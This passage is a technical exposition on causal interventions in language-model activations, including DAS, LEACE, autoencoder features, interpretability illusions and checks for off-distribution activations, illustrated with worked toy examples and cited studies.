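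We can remove this error by computing the difference separately for quoted and unquoted sentences, then averaging the two results, since both differences are (1, 0). But this only corrects for variables the researcher has thought of and labelled. Questions in natural text may also be shorter, more informal or more often addressed to someone, and each of these differences contributes to δ.

### Swapping a subspace between unmatched inputs

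Instead of adding a fixed vector, a researcher can copy one part of the activation from a second input. Call the input under study the base and the second input the source. If the columns of a matrix V are k perpendicular directions of length 1, the swap is

h′ = h_base + V Vᵀ (h_source − h_base).

The new activation takes the source's value along k chosen directions and keeps the base's value along all others. If k equals the full dimension of the activation, this is ordinary donor replacement. If k is smaller, the base and source can differ in any other way, as long as those differences lie outside the chosen subspace.

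Suppose the base is an unquoted statement, (0, 0), and the source is a quoted question, (1, 1). Copying the whole activation from the source gives (1, 1). Copying only its component along the direction (1, 0) gives (1, 0), which is the right counterfactual. The difficulty is finding that direction.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns it from examples. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) contrasts it with earlier searches, which assumed that each variable occupies a particular set of neurons. DAS rotates the activation with a learned orthogonal matrix R and tries to gather the variable into the first k rotated coordinates. It also needs a causal model, a simple hypothetical algorithm that gives the correct output after the variable changes. In the punctuation task, the algorithm determines whether the sentence is a question, then picks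 the mark. Training works as follows:

1. Draw a base and a source, and save the activation of each at the chosen layer and position.
2. Rotate both activations, replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotate back.
3. Let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Ask the causal model what the output should be. If the base is a statement and the source a question, the answer is a question mark.
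5. Adjust R by gradient descent to make that output more probable, leaving the model's own weights alone.

The loss over N such pairs is

L_DAS = −(1/N) Σ log p(c | x, h′),

where c is the output that the causal model prescribes for base x. Researchers then measure interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new pairs on which the network gives the prescribed output.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee that DAS has found the right direction. In the example, the four kinds of sentence give 16 combinations of base and source. Swapping along the direction of δ, (1, 0.6), gives the prescribed mark in all 16, as does swapping along (1, 0). But when the base is an unquoted statement and the source is a quoted question, swapping along δ produces roughly (1.18, 0.71) and a d of 3.1, whereas an unquoted question should have a d of 1. The swap has also transferred most of the quotation feature. Scoring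 only the choice of mark misses this, so the researcher would also have to compare d itself or test an output that depends on quotation, such as the probability of a closing quotation mark.

### Erasing a concept

Erasure removes a variable's information without putting a new value in its place. An early linear method, iterative nullspace projection (Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), trains a linear classifier to predict the variable, projects the activations onto the subspace that has no effect on the classifier's output, and repeats with a new classifier until prediction fails. Each round removes another direction, so the method may remove much more than the variable. A 2022 successor from the same group looks for a single small subspace by training the projection against a classifier that predicts the variable. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025)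 places both methods in a literature built on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces.

LEACE, or least-squares concept erasure, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, replaces the search with a formula. No linear classifier can beat a constant guess if every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with the label. For a label with two values, that is the same as making the two class means equal. LEACE makes the smallest average change, in squared distance, that achieves this. With Σ as the covariance matrix of the activations and μ as their mean, the formula for a two-valued label is

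h′ = h − b(h) δ, where b(h) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

The vector δ is again the difference between the class means, and b(h) measures how far the activation lies towards one class.

In the example, b works out as q − 0.5. LEACE therefore moves every question back by half of δ and every statement forward by half of δ:

| Sentence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted question | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.7) |
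| Unquoted question | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.3) |
| Quoted statement | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1.3) |
| Unquoted statement | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.3) |

Questions and statements now both average (0.5, 0.5), but the quotation coordinate has also moved by 0.3 in every row. The method is designed to do this, because quotation helps predict whether a sentence is a question. It is a problem if the researcher wants the effect of the question variable alone.

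A small non-linear network can still learn to recover the class from the erased activations, because the second coordinate is 0.7 or −0.3 for questions and 1.3 or 0.3 for statements. The later layers of a transformer are also non-linear, so if behaviour persists after a linear erasure, the model may not need the concept, or it may be using a form of it that the erasure left behind.

### Setting a learned feature

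A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions without labels. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature values, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the directions. To give feature j the value c, a researcher can compute

h′ = h + (c − f_j(h)) v_j,

where f_j(h) is the feature's current value and v_j is its direction. A natural choice for c is the feature's average value on inputs that carry the desired label.

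The formula adds only the change in one feature to the original activation. Editing the list of features and decoding all of it would also introduce the autoencoder's reconstruction error. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) passed activations from layer 25 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct through an autoencoder without changing any features, and found that the reconstructions differed measurably from natural activations. They also point out that some experiments multiply feature values by up to 15, which may take a feature far outside its usual range.

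Labels are still needed to find which feature, if any, corresponds to the variable. Arad and colleagues report a benchmark comparison on questions about cities, such as "Paris is on the continent of". The aim is to change one attribute of a city, such as its continent, without changing the others. In this test, the feature values come from a second input rather than a researcher's choice. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

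| What the swap replaces | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 53% (62%) | 47% (53%) | 47% (57%) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 64% (72%) | 50% (57%) | 55% (57%) |
| A subspace learned by DAS | 75% (83%) | 58% (64%) | 63% (70%) |

Swapping the whole activation does worst, presumably because it changes every attribute at once. DAS does best, but it has the advantage of training directly on the outputs that the test scores. The autoencoder learned its features without continent or language labels, and the researcher only chose among those features.

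### What each construction assumes

All four constructions depend on labels, on a linear code, and on keeping other variables out of the change, but in different ways.

| Construction | Labels it needs | What it assumes about the code | How a correlated variable gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-mean difference | The variable's value on many inputs | One shift suits every input | Its average difference between the classes becomes part of the shift |
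| Subspace swap with DAS | The variable's value, and the correct output after a change | A linear subspace holds the variable | The subspace overlaps with the other variable |
| Linear erasure | The variable's value on many inputs | Later layers read the variable linearly | Erasure removes whatever linearly predicts the label |
| Feature setting | None to learn the features, some to identify one | One feature corresponds to the variable | The feature responds to both variables |

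Labelling errors affect the methods differently. If the two classes are equally common and 10% of the labels in each are wrong at random, the measured class-mean difference shrinks to 80% of its true length, because each average includes some of the other class. The intervention then underestimates the effect. With a large sample, these random errors do not affect LEACE, because its formula gives the same result if δ becomes shorter but keeps its direction. They affect DAS more directly, because a wrong label makes the causal model specify the wrong output. Errors that depend on the content are worse for all of these methods. For example, if annotators tend to overlook questions outside quotation marks, δ points further towards quotation.

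The linear assumption can fail completely. Suppose one class is split equally between the activations (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the other between (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both classes have the mean (0.5, 0.5), so the class-mean difference is zero and LEACE changes nothing. A later MLP layer could still separate the classes by computing whether the two coordinates match.

### Counterfactual latent vectors

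DAS learns from the model's output, and the example with 16 combinations showed how little the output may reveal. Grant and colleagues add information about what the altered activation should look like. If an intervention on an unquoted statement works, the result should resemble the activation of an unquoted question, and the dataset may contain many of those. They average m natural activations that already have the desired combination of labels:

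h_CL = (1/m) Σ h(x_i).

This average is a counterfactual latent vector, or CL vector. The x_i don't have to match the base in wording or length. The average becomes a training target through the loss

L_CL = ½ ‖h′ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(h′, h_CL),

in which the first term penalises the distance between the altered activation and the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. The total loss is εL_CL + L_DAS, where ε sets the weight of the new term.

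The new loss distinguishes the two directions, which accuracy could not do. For an unquoted statement with a quoted question as its source, the CL vector is the average unquoted question, (1, 0). Swapping along (1, 0) reaches it exactly, while swapping along (1, 0.6) ends at (1.18, 0.71), a squared distance of 0.53 away. This works only because the labels include quotation. If they covered only whether a sentence is a question, the target would be the average of all questions, (1, 0.8), and the loss would be lower for the wrong direction, with a squared distance of 0.04 against 0.64 for the right one. CL vectors also require examples of the desired combination, so this one could not be computed if every question in the data were quoted.

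Grant and colleagues tested a modified version of the CL loss on synthetic activations. This version compares the altered activation with the target separately within each variable's learned subspace, so it ignores differences elsewhere. It also treats the target as fixed during each training step, so the search cannot reduce the loss by moving the target. The synthetic activations had two meaningful dimensions and 16 of noise. The first meaningful dimension was centred on −1 or 1 and the second on a whole number from 0 to 4, which gave ten classes, and a small network learned to tell them apart. The researchers trained one alignment with only the output loss and another with only the modified CL loss.

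The earth mover's distance between the altered activations and natural ones is roughly the average distance that the points in one set must move to turn it into the other. Along the two meaningful dimensions, it was 0.032 with the output loss and 0.007 with the CL loss. Interchange intervention accuracy was 0.997 and 0.9988, respectively, so the CL loss brought the activations much closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy.

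Keeping activations closer to natural ones might matter little if accuracy is already near its ceiling, so the researchers also tested transfer. They trained alignments on four closely spaced classes and tested them on four widely spaced ones, and the reverse. Alignments trained with the CL loss transferred better. Across 30 training runs, an increase of 0.1 in the earth mover's distance was associated with a drop of about 3.4 percentage points in accuracy on the unfamiliar classes, and distance accounted for 73% of the variance. This is a correlation within one family of small synthetic tasks, but it suggests that unnatural activations can be a warning sign even when accuracy on familiar data is almost perfect.

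A more realistic test added the original CL loss to an existing experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama. The experiment used Boundless DAS, a variant that also learns how large the subspace should be. With a small weight on the CL loss, the altered activations moved closer to natural ones and accuracy stayed the same or perhaps rose slightly, so the loss can work at this scale. However, the task used continuous numerical values, and few existing inputs had exactly the right combination, so a suitable token sequence had to be generated for every intervention. This was possible because the task followed a template. It is unclear how well the method works on free text, where such a sequence may be as hard to write as a matched partner. Even when the altered activations are closer to natural ones, the model may not process them in its usual way.

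### Moving along a curve

A CL vector is an average, so if natural activations lie on a circle, it falls inside the circle. For example, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on a circle of radius 1, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), is only 0.71 from the centre. Adding a class-mean difference can also move an activation off the circle.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched that distribution. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations formed a smooth curve, with nearby means at nearby points.

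They then tried to change the model's prediction from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. The straight-line method adds half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300:

h′ = h + ½ (μ₇₀₀ − μ₃₀₀).

Moving along this line was meant to change only the predicted mean, but by the time the mean reached 500, the predictions had also spread out much more widely than intended. This happened because the line leaves the curve. It wasn't caused by a correlation in the data, as in the quotation example, because every distribution in the data had the same standard deviation.

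The alternative is to compute the average activation at many intermediate means and fit a spline, a smooth curve, through them. Moving the activation along the spline kept the spread much closer to 100 while the mean rose. A related method, which interpolates between linear classifiers trained to recognise the different means, also preserved the spread better than a straight line did, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

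Curved paths require more labels than straight ones because the researcher needs examples at several points between the endpoints. These are easy to produce for a mean, but it is less clear what would lie between a question and a statement, or between two countries. Sarfati and colleagues acknowledge that continuous scales are harder to identify in natural language. Other work from 2026 uses a generative model of activations to project altered activations back towards natural ones, so the researcher doesn't need to name the scale.

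### When the alignment does the computing

Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that DAS can give meaningless results if it learns a curved transformation, instead of a rotation, to fit a curved code. Let φ be any invertible function that maps an activation to new coordinates. A swap replaces some of those coordinates with the source's and applies φ⁻¹ to return to an ordinary activation. With no limit on φ, every network that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with every algorithm for that task. This holds under fairly weak conditions, mainly that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for every possible output, each layer has some activation that leads to it.

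Under these conditions, an unrestricted φ can make the network pass the test by computing the algorithm's variable itself. Since each input has its own activation, φ can in effect identify the input, compute the variable's value for it, and store that value in a coordinate. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can map the result to an activation that leads to the prescribed output.

Experiments show that gradient descent can find such functions. The experiments tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the IOI task, using an algorithm whose one internal variable is the order of the two names. With a flexible φ, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. For the largest model, accuracy with an eight-layer φ was almost perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step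 3,000. With rotations, accuracy instead rose roughly in step with the model's own performance.

One reply is to use only linear maps until there is evidence against them. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) write in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although there were examples in small networks trained on special tasks. The curves in Llama-3.2 do not necessarily contradict this, because a curve can lie inside a linear subspace of a few dimensions. Swapping the whole subspace copies the source's position on the curve exactly. A linear swap can therefore still work if the subspace's dimension, k, is large enough to contain the curve, although moving the activation in a straight line would not follow it.

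A second reply, supported by the 2025 study itself, is that learned alignments can be tested for generalisation. When the training and test sentences used different names, the flexible alignment failed on the test set. This suggests that it had memorised facts about particular names instead of finding a variable that the model uses. Testing on new words, templates and topics is therefore a useful check for any learned alignment, but passing isn't proof, since the flexible alignments did generalise to new sentences with familiar names.

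Moderate flexibility may still be useful. Arad and colleagues report that two non-linear extensions of DAS reached 84% and 83% on the continent questions in Llama-3.1, compared with 75% for DAS itself. The simpler extension did as well as the more flexible one on these questions, but no better than DAS on a variable in two-digit addition. Arad and colleagues call for further controls to establish that the gains come from variables in the model, not from variables the extension has learned to compute.

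### False features under linear maps

Restricting φ to linear maps does not remove the problem either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes interventions that connect two unrelated directions in a model, one that distinguishes inputs by some property and another that changes the output. The paper calls the resulting false variable a parasite feature.

A rotation reads and writes along the same direction. A general linear map can read along one direction and write along another. For a single coordinate, the swap becomes

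h′ = h_base + w_out · (w_inᵀ(h_source − h_base)), with w_inᵀw_out = 1.

Suppose one coordinate of the activation encodes the gender of a sentence's subject, and another determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. Let w_in pick out the gender coordinate, and let w_out point along gender plus a large multiple of verb number. Copying "gender" from the source then also changes the verb, so the model appears to predict "are" instead of "is" because the subject is a woman, which no competent model of English does.

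Sutter and colleagues found such an alignment in Pythia-1B using a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than ordinary DAS. Rotations alone had a weaker effect. They also prove that parasite features can exist with rotations, but only under stricter conditions.

The second case is harder to dismiss, because researchers had plausibly proposed the variable. In two-digit addition, a model might compute whether to carry a one from the units to the tens. 27 + 64 has a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so swapping the carry variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. In Llama-3.1 8B, which solves over 99% of these sums, rotations fail to find this variable, but the slightly more flexible map finds one that controls the answer well.

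Two checks indicated that the variable was a parasite. First, the researchers moved activations across the two-dimensional space that the map had found and recorded the output at each point. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the output changed along the other. In contrast, when they tested a genuine variable, the subject's number in ordinary verb agreement, each class of input lay in the region that produced its own output. Second, they removed the two-dimensional space, and accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random spaces of the same size gave an average accuracy of 99.12%. Other components might have compensated for the loss, so this second result is not conclusive by itself. The researchers also found that the same carry signal could change answers by amounts other than 10, which is hard to reconcile with a mechanism for carrying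 a one.

The model may still compute a carry somewhere, perhaps in a non-linear form. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree under every corresponding intervention without this agreement showing where the network represents each variable. Neither check on the carry variable needs matched pairs. The first needs labelled inputs and a measure of the output, and the second needs only the task.

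## Checking whether the altered activation is one the model could produce

An intervention can change a model's output through a mechanism that the model never uses on its own. One warning sign is an off-distribution activation, an internal state that no natural input would produce. Every method described so far, including patching with a matched pair, can create such activations, so researchers need ways to detect them and to judge when they undermine a conclusion.

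### How two natural activations combine into an unnatural one

Grant and colleagues use a simple example to show that mixing parts of two natural activations can produce an unnatural one. Suppose the natural activations of some class have two coordinates and fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. The rightmost activation is c + (r, 0) and the topmost is c + (0, r). Copying the first coordinate of the rightmost activation into the topmost one gives c + (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, about 41% further than the edge of the disc.

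Most other shapes have the same problem, because patches like this always stay within the natural set only if the values one coordinate can take never depend on the others. Among convex shapes, which have no dents or holes, only a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes meets this condition. A subspace swap does the same thing along rotated axes, so the box would have to line up with whatever rotation the researcher used.

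Grant and colleagues also found the effect in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using autoencoder reconstructions, class-mean differences and Boundless DAS. In each case, the earth mover's distance between altered and natural activations was larger than the distance among natural activations. The researchers stress that this alone does not make the methods invalid.

### A decision that flips through a silent unit

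A small circuit from the same paper shows how an unnatural activation can mislead. The circuit takes an activation with four coordinates, h₁ to h₄, and feeds it to three hidden units. Each unit applies the ReLU function, which outputs zero unless its input is positive:

- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The circuit adds the three outputs and returns class A if the total is positive and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations, which average to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for B, so the class-mean difference is δ = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

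| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, plus δ: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, plus δ: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Adding δ flips both class B decisions to A, but through different units. For the first activation, the flip comes entirely through unit 3, which is inactive for all four natural activations. This flip shows that adding δ makes the circuit output A, but not how the circuit recognises natural members of class A. For the second activation, the flip comes through unit 1, which also responds to a natural member of class A.

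Grant and colleagues call unit 3 a hidden pathway. They use the term for any unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural activations in a given context but becomes active and affects behaviour under an intervention. Both altered activations in the table are unnatural, but only the first uses a hidden pathway.

Hidden pathways can also cause dormant behavioural changes, which have no visible effect in some contexts but change the model's behaviour in others. To demonstrate this, Grant and colleagues add a class C and a context value v, which comes from elsewhere in the network. The circuit now chooses the class with the highest score, and A wins ties with B:

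- A: unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3
- B: 0.25
- C: unit 3 + v − 1

For the first altered activation, unit 3 outputs 0.5, so the scores are 0.25, 0.25 and v − 0.5. If v is 0.5, the circuit chooses A, as the researcher intended. If v is 1, it chooses C. No natural activation would lead to C at v = 1, because when unit 3 outputs 0, C can win only if v is above 1.25. An experiment that used only low values of v would not reveal the problem.

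### The subspace illusion

A hidden pathway can exist even in a purely linear layer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe one that can arise when a researcher swaps a single direction between two inputs. They call the result an interpretability illusion. The swapped direction is a blend of two others:

- A disconnected direction differs between the two inputs, but later layers ignore it.
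- A dormant direction could change the output, but it has the same value on both inputs.

Swapping either of these alone has no effect, but swapping a blend of the two can have a large effect. In the punctuation task, suppose one coordinate is 2 on questions and 0 on statements, but later layers ignore it. Suppose a second coordinate is always 0, but raising it by 1 would raise the logit difference d by 4. A question is then (2, 0) and a statement is (0, 0).

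The researcher now swaps the value along the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2, from the question into the statement. The question's value along it is √2 and the statement's is 0, so the patch adds √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1). The second coordinate rises from 0 to 1 and d rises by 4, so the researcher could wrongly conclude that this direction encodes the variable that decides the punctuation. Copying both coordinates from the question would have given (2, 0) and left d unchanged. An effect from swapping part of a component is therefore a warning sign if swapping the whole component has no effect.

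The illusion can also be described as changing one of two parts of an activation that normally cancel. In an example from Grant and colleagues, the decision is the sign of h₁ − h₂ + (h₃ + h₄)/2, and h₁ always equals h₂ on natural inputs. Copying h₂ from the activation (3, 3, −1, −1) into (1, 1, 1, 1) gives (1, 3, 1, 1). This changes the result from 1 to −1, although h₁ and h₂ together never affect the decision on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models, though it could arise if the inputs to a layer vary in only a few directions.

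Makelov and colleagues expect the illusion to be common in the hidden layers of MLPs. In GPT-2 small, each MLP's output matrix reduces 3,072 hidden values to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 directions have no effect on later layers. They argue that an illusory direction probably exists in every MLP layer between two components that communicate a feature through the residual stream, and they find it implausible that all these layers represent the feature.

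On the IOI task, they used DAS to find a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to carry the position of a name, although Wang and colleagues had found that this layer contributes little. They also found a direction that does seem to carry the position, and supported this with experiments on the mechanism as well as the final output. They think swaps in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion. They also use the same idea to explain how editing weights in a layer that doesn't store a fact can still change that fact, since the edit can activate a dormant pathway.

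Makelov et al. (2023) test for an illusion by splitting the direction into a part that the next matrix maps to zero and a part that affects the matrix's output, then swapping only the second part. If most of the effect disappears, they call the direction illusory. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test can label a good direction illusory.

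Their example is a small network that Makelov and colleagues had used to explain the illusion. It copies a number x to its output. The hidden layer is (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second value plus the third, so only the third value contributes to the output. When the source input is 5 and the original input is 1, a successful swap should raise the output from 1 to 5.

| Direction | Output after swapping the whole direction | Only the part the output reads | The same part, rescaled to length 1 |
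|---|---|---|---|
| The third value: (0, 0, 1) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| The illusory blend: (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Wu and colleagues calculate the 1.8. The accepted direction loses 80% of its effect, so the test would classify it as an illusion. Wu and colleagues expect the loss to be even larger if the two parts are rescaled to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do. But in this network, rescaling eliminates the loss for both directions. Neither version of the test favours the accepted direction over the illusory one. However, the network has only one output, so it reads only one direction. The test may be more informative in an MLP layer, which has hundreds of outputs.

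Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a good representation will often overlap with those directions. They would treat such a case, if confirmed in a real model, as interesting evidence of latent causal structure. But they doubt the evidence from GPT-2. Swaps in MLP layers produced the intended answer at most 4.2% of the time, although the model solves 91.6% of the prompts. Makelov and colleagues had measured the shift in the logit difference, which can be large without changing the answer.

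The point about overlap is a good reason not to reject a direction just because later layers ignore part of it, but it doesn't show that the model uses the dormant part. In the punctuation example, the second coordinate is 0 on every natural sentence, so it cannot explain why the model ends any of them with a question mark. Grant and colleagues note that dormant directions, by definition, don't vary across inputs. Moving an activation along them therefore takes it off its natural distribution.

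### When leaving the distribution matters

Redwood Research criticizes zero and mean ablation for moving activations outside their usual distribution. Li and Janson consider this criterion too broad for internal components, since almost any edit has this effect. Researchers who study the importance of a model's inputs partly address the problem by drawing each replacement from the values that are plausible given the other inputs. For example, they fill in a pixel based on the pixels around it. Inside a network, the original value would often be the only plausible one given the surrounding activations, so the replacement would change nothing.

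Li and Janson instead ask whether the replacement inserts false or inconsistent information. Under this criterion, an unusual value is harmless if later layers treat it like the original, but even a natural activation is harmful if it makes the model treat the input as a different one.

According to Grant and colleagues, whether it is harmful to use an activation the model could not produce depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. Suppose an intervention changes an activation h to h + v, where the next weight matrix W maps v to zero. Then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v does not undermine a claim about the matrix's output. It may undermine a claim about what individual weights contribute, because their contributions change even though the changes cancel in the sum. A researcher may also add v deliberately, to confirm that it does not affect later layers.

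In another of their examples, a variable affects the output only through its sign. Replacing a value of 5 with 2 may create a combination of variable values that never occurs naturally. But both values are positive, so the output stays the same, and the change is harmless if the claim is only about which direction represents the variable.

Li and Janson's criterion suits the question of how much a model loses without a component, but a claim about how the model processes natural inputs also requires the effect to occur through a pathway that natural inputs use. In the ReLU circuit, the first altered activation produces the intended answer, but through a unit that no natural input activates. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general method for identifying which departures from natural activations are harmful for every claim.

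### Comparing angle and length

The check that takes the least compute compares the altered activation with the original by cosine similarity and norm ratio. Cosine similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, and the norm ratio is the altered vector's length divided by the original's. Both numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how much natural activations differ from one another.

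In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) report both measures along with their natural variation. They study how Gemma 3 27B rates its confidence in an answer it has already given, and conclude that the model stores its confidence at the line break after the answer and retrieves it when stating a rating. In one experiment, they steer the model by adding the difference between the mean activations of high-confidence and low-confidence trials. In others, they restore the original activation after corrupting the answer, or replace the activation with a mean.

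The table shows their results for the line break at layer 25. The natural range comes from comparing pairs of activations across 3,000 trials.

| Intervention | Cosine similarity | Norm ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Steering at strength 2 | 0.999 | 0.96 to 1.04 |
| Steering at strength 5 | 0.992 to 0.994 | 0.91 to 1.10 |
| Restoring after corruption | 0.999 | 0.94 |
| Mean ablation | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| Natural pairs, 5th to 95th percentile | 0.998 to 1.000 | 0.90 to 1.10 |

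Kumaran and colleagues conclude that all their interventions stayed within natural variation, because every cosine similarity was above 0.99 and every norm ratio was between 0.91 and 1.10. The norm ratios support this, but the cosine similarities for stronger steering do not, because they fall below the 5th percentile for natural pairs. Activations at this position point in nearly the same direction whatever the question, so even a small change of angle is unusual. At strength 5, the cosine similarity is 0.992 and the steering vector is 15% as long as the activation itself. The researchers extend their conclusion to a fourth experiment, in which they swapped activations between trials, but give no figures for it.

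They made the same comparison at the next token, where the interventions changed the activation by a similar amount but had almost no effect on confidence. Restoring the activation at the line break recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4% at the next token. This is good evidence that general disruption doesn't explain the effect, but it doesn't rule out a hidden pathway, because later layers may have a way of reading the line break that they lack for the next token.

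In the ReLU circuit, this check misses an altered activation that depends on a silent unit. Both altered activations have a cosine similarity of 0.80 with each natural member of class A, while the two natural members have a similarity of only 0.50 with each other. The altered activations are also 94% as long as the natural ones, so neither looks unusual by these measures.

### Measuring distance from natural activations

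A more demanding check compares the whole set of altered activations with a set of natural ones. The natural set should contain what the researcher was trying to imitate, such as activations from natural questions if the intervention turns statements into questions. The distance between two natural samples provides a baseline.

Grant and colleagues also measure how far individual activations lie from natural ones. To compute their local PCA distance, they take the natural activations nearest to the altered one and find the few directions that account for at least 95% of the variance among these neighbours. The distance is how far the altered activation lies from the flat surface those directions span. In the ReLU circuit, both altered activations lie 0.5 from the line through the two natural members of class A, so this check flags both but doesn't show which one uses the hidden pathway.

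The result also depends on which part of the model the researcher measures. After resampling ablation, for example, the overwritten component looks natural by itself, so the researcher can detect the mismatch only by measuring that component together with its untouched neighbours, or by measuring activations in later layers.

### Looking for new activity

To find hidden pathways directly, a researcher can record which later units are active on natural inputs with the intended label, then look for any others that become active after the intervention. In the circuit, this identifies unit 3. Many language models use smoother activation functions than ReLU, so their units have no clear off state. In those models, the researcher can check whether a unit's value leaves its natural range. The natural sample has to be large, since a unit that seems inactive may just be active only on rare inputs.

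This check may miss the subspace illusion, because a dormant direction can have small components on many units. It would be more reliable to test whether the intervention moves the activation along directions in which natural activations hardly vary.

### Repeating the intervention in other contexts

Grant and colleagues suggest a test for whether the unnatural part of an activation affects the output. They project the altered activation onto the flat surface through its natural neighbours, call the remainder v, and add v to many natural activations. They classify v as harmless if the output never changes by more than a small tolerance. They warn that the test is approximate, especially when dormant changes are possible.

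In their circuit, whether v looks harmless depends on which output is checked. For the first altered activation, v is (0, 0, 0, −0.5). Adding v to the four natural activations changes none of the decisions, so it looks harmless, even though v is what activates unit 3 in the altered activation. The totals reveal the problem, because they rise from 0.25 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1 for the two members of class A.

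Dormant changes are the hardest to rule out because nobody can test every context. Grant and colleagues recommend at least testing whether the effect depends on context and reporting how far the activations moved. When Kumaran and colleagues repeated their experiments with numerical ratings, two more datasets and two more models, the line break remained important in nearly every case. In the reasoning model Magistral Small, mean ablation at the line break had no effect, which they attribute to copies of the confidence information elsewhere in the written reasoning. Agreement across these settings makes an accidental pathway less likely but doesn't rule one out.

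### Projecting back onto natural activations

If an altered activation fails these checks, a researcher can try moving it to a nearby point that looks natural. In the ReLU circuit, Grant and colleagues project onto the line segment between the two natural members of class A. The first altered activation becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), unit 3 outputs 0, and the total drops to 0, so the flip disappears. They take this to confirm that leaving the natural distribution caused the flip.

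But the second altered activation lands on the same point and loses its flip as well, even though that flip came through unit 1. The shared point is the average of the two natural members of class A, and the circuit doesn't classify this average as A. So an effect that disappears after projection isn't proof of a hidden pathway, because a point between natural activations may be just as unnatural as the one it replaces.

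Counterfactual latent vectors are averages too, and Grant and colleagues caution that training towards them reduces the risk of hidden pathways without eliminating it.

### A diffusion model of activations

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, learn what natural activations look like instead of assuming that they lie on a flat surface. They use a diffusion model, a type of network best known for generating images, which learns to recover examples from noise. The training data are one billion residual-stream activations from the middle layer of a Llama model reading web text. Training mixes each activation z₀ with random noise ε:

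z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε.

At t = 0 the mixture is the natural activation, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the activation to the noise. Moving step by step in the opposite direction removes the noise.

To repair an altered activation, they proceed as follows:

1. Alter the activation as usual, and rescale it to match the training data.
2. Mix it with an equal share of noise, which corresponds to t = 0.5.
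3. Remove the noise in about 20 steps.
4. Undo the rescaling, and let the language model continue from the result.

More noise allows a larger correction but preserves less of the intended change.

Luo and colleagues used the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets, to test how natural the diffusion model's activations are. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the distance from natural activations was 0.53 for activations generated from pure noise and 1.99 for reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, compared with 0.22 between two natural samples. The diffusion model's advantage over the autoencoder was smaller for an 8-billion-parameter model, where the distances were 5.93 for the diffusion model, 6.91 for the autoencoder and 2.60 between natural samples. Replacing the larger model's activations with reconstructions raised its language-modelling loss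 by 0.05 with the diffusion model and by 0.20 with the autoencoder.

Luo and colleagues also found that the repair made steered text more fluent for the same strength of the intended concept, whether they steered towards positive sentiment, autoencoder features or personality traits. In one example, steering towards scientific testing methods made the model keep repeating a phrase about determining a method. With the repair, it produced a readable sentence about testing. Larger diffusion models trained with more compute did better.

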